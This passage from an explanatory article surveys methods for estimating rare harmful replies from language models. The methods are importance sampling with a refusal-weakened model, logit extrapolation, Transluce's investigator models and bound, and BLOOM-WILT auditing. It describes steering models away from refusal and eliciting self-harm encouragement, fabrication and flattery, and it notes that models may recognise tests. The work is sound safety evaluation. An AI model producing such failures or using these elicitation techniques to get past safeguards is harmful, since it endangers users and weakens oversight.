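| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these harmful answers may be judge errors, which add up over 10,000 tries. The ranking of models is more informative because the same judge scored them all. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe after one reply but not after 10,000.

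To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling over replies. They make a less safe version of the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, and sample replies from that version. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it:

weight = p(y | x) / q(y | x)

Here p is the original model, q is the less safe version, x is the prompt and y is the reply. If q is 10,000 times as likely as p to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

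The less safe version must not differ too much from the original, or a few replies with very large weights will dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore mix the two models' predictions and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas direct sampling of that many would find no failure about 95% of the time.

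The method also worked for accidental failures. In tests with innocent but leading questions, it estimated how often models made things up or flattered the user, and it improved most on direct sampling when these failures were rarest.

This method estimates the probability of a harmful reply to one prompt, and a slightly different prompt can have a very different probability. Another model reworded 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be almost useless for predicting how often harmful replies occur across everyone who asks the same question.

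Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, this test gives little evidence of how the method would handle a new kind of prompt.

Logit Path Extrapolation, another 2026 method, uses a less safe version of the model differently. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The method mixes the logits of the two versions:

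mixed logit = α · original + (1 − α) · less safe

With α = 1, the mixture is the original model, and with α = 0 it is the less safe version. The method samples replies at intermediate values, where compliance is fairly common, and plots the logarithm of the compliance rate against α. It then extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimated rate for the original model is about 0.03%.

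Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to predict which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies, and did better than importance sampling. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, but not that each estimated rate is accurate. The straight line it extrapolates is a pattern observed in one small model, without a theoretical guarantee.

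Both methods estimate how rare failures are among replies to one prompt, and both can be wrong if the original model and the less safe version fail in different ways. Suppose a model has instructions never to name the colour purple. The less safe version nearly always breaks the rule by writing "purple", while the original occasionally slips by writing "violet". Samples from the less safe version would contain few of the original's typical failures. Importance sampling would give the right answer with enough samples, but with a realistic number it could miss most of the risk. Extending a line fitted mainly to "purple" failures would miss it too. Both methods also need access to the model's internals or its full token probabilities, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

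### Searching for realistic prompts and plausible replies

Other researchers search for failures, as jailbreak algorithms do, but try to keep the conversation realistic and check how likely the original model is to produce the reply. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains investigator models to write ordinary-looking prompts that elicit a described behaviour. Training is hard when the behaviour is rare, because nearly every prompt fails to elicit it and gives the investigator nothing to learn from.

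Transluce's solution is the propensity bound, or PRBO. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, explain, it samples replies from a modified model that shows the behaviour more readily, then adjusts for how likely the original model would have been to write them. A bound of this kind can take the form

log(average score under p) ≥ average under q of [log s(y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

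where s(y) is a positive score for how well reply y matches the description, p is the original model and q is the modified one. Suppose every reply from the modified model fully matches the description, with a score of 1, and the original model is a thousandth as likely to write each one. The right-hand side is then log(0.001), so the original model must show the behaviour at least 0.1% of the time. It may do so more often, because it may also show the behaviour in ways that the modified model never does.

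The bound is thus a minimum for how often the behaviour occurs in replies to one prompt, not an estimate. Its main use is to guide the search. An investigator that raises the bound from one in a billion to one in a million is making progress, even if the original model hasn't yet shown the behaviour in any sampled reply. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles Transluce, the investigators found previously unknown problems in large open models, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts, a failure that optimising strings of unrelated tokens would not reveal.

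BLOOM-WILT, from 2026, also searches for plausible failures but doesn't calculate a bound. It builds on BLOOM, Anthropic's automated testing tool, in which an "auditor" model reads a description of a behaviour, invents situations where it might occur and plays the user. A judge then scores the conversations. One harmless test behaviour was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, such as an explanation of why food browns when it cooks.

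WILT changes both sides of the conversation. The auditor revises its strategy based on the scores of earlier conversations, much as PAIR does. The method also shifts the target model's token probabilities towards those it would have if told to show the behaviour. To keep the replies plausible, it excludes any token that is too improbable under the unmodified model. Across four small models, WILT found more of the behaviour than ordinary BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. In the test for encouragement of self-harm on Qwen3.5-4B, the average behaviour score rose from 51% to 100%, while the average token probability under the unmodified model rose from 51% to 56%.

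Those token probabilities show that the replies are plausible, but not how often the model would give them. Suppose a 200-token reply begins with a token the model would choose 1% of the time, and every later token has a probability of 60%. The average is still almost 60%, although the model would begin only one reply in 100 that way. A reply with several such choices would be far rarer. BLOOM-WILT therefore limits how improbable each step of a reply can be, but doesn't measure how rare the prompts or replies are. The auditor's situations can also be contrived, and a capable model may recognise them as tests.

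Neither method gives P(x), the share of real queries that resemble the prompts it finds. In the Transluce talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann says these techniques reveal situations in which a model may misbehave, but not how likely those situations are in the real world. She suggests measuring the behaviour in real user data where possible, or building realistic simulated users to compare models. For example, a company could take a prompt from an investigator, look for similar messages in its own traffic and estimate the elicitation probability of each. This would work for a question that many people ask in their own words, but a search for an optimised suffix would probably find no matches until someone published the suffix.
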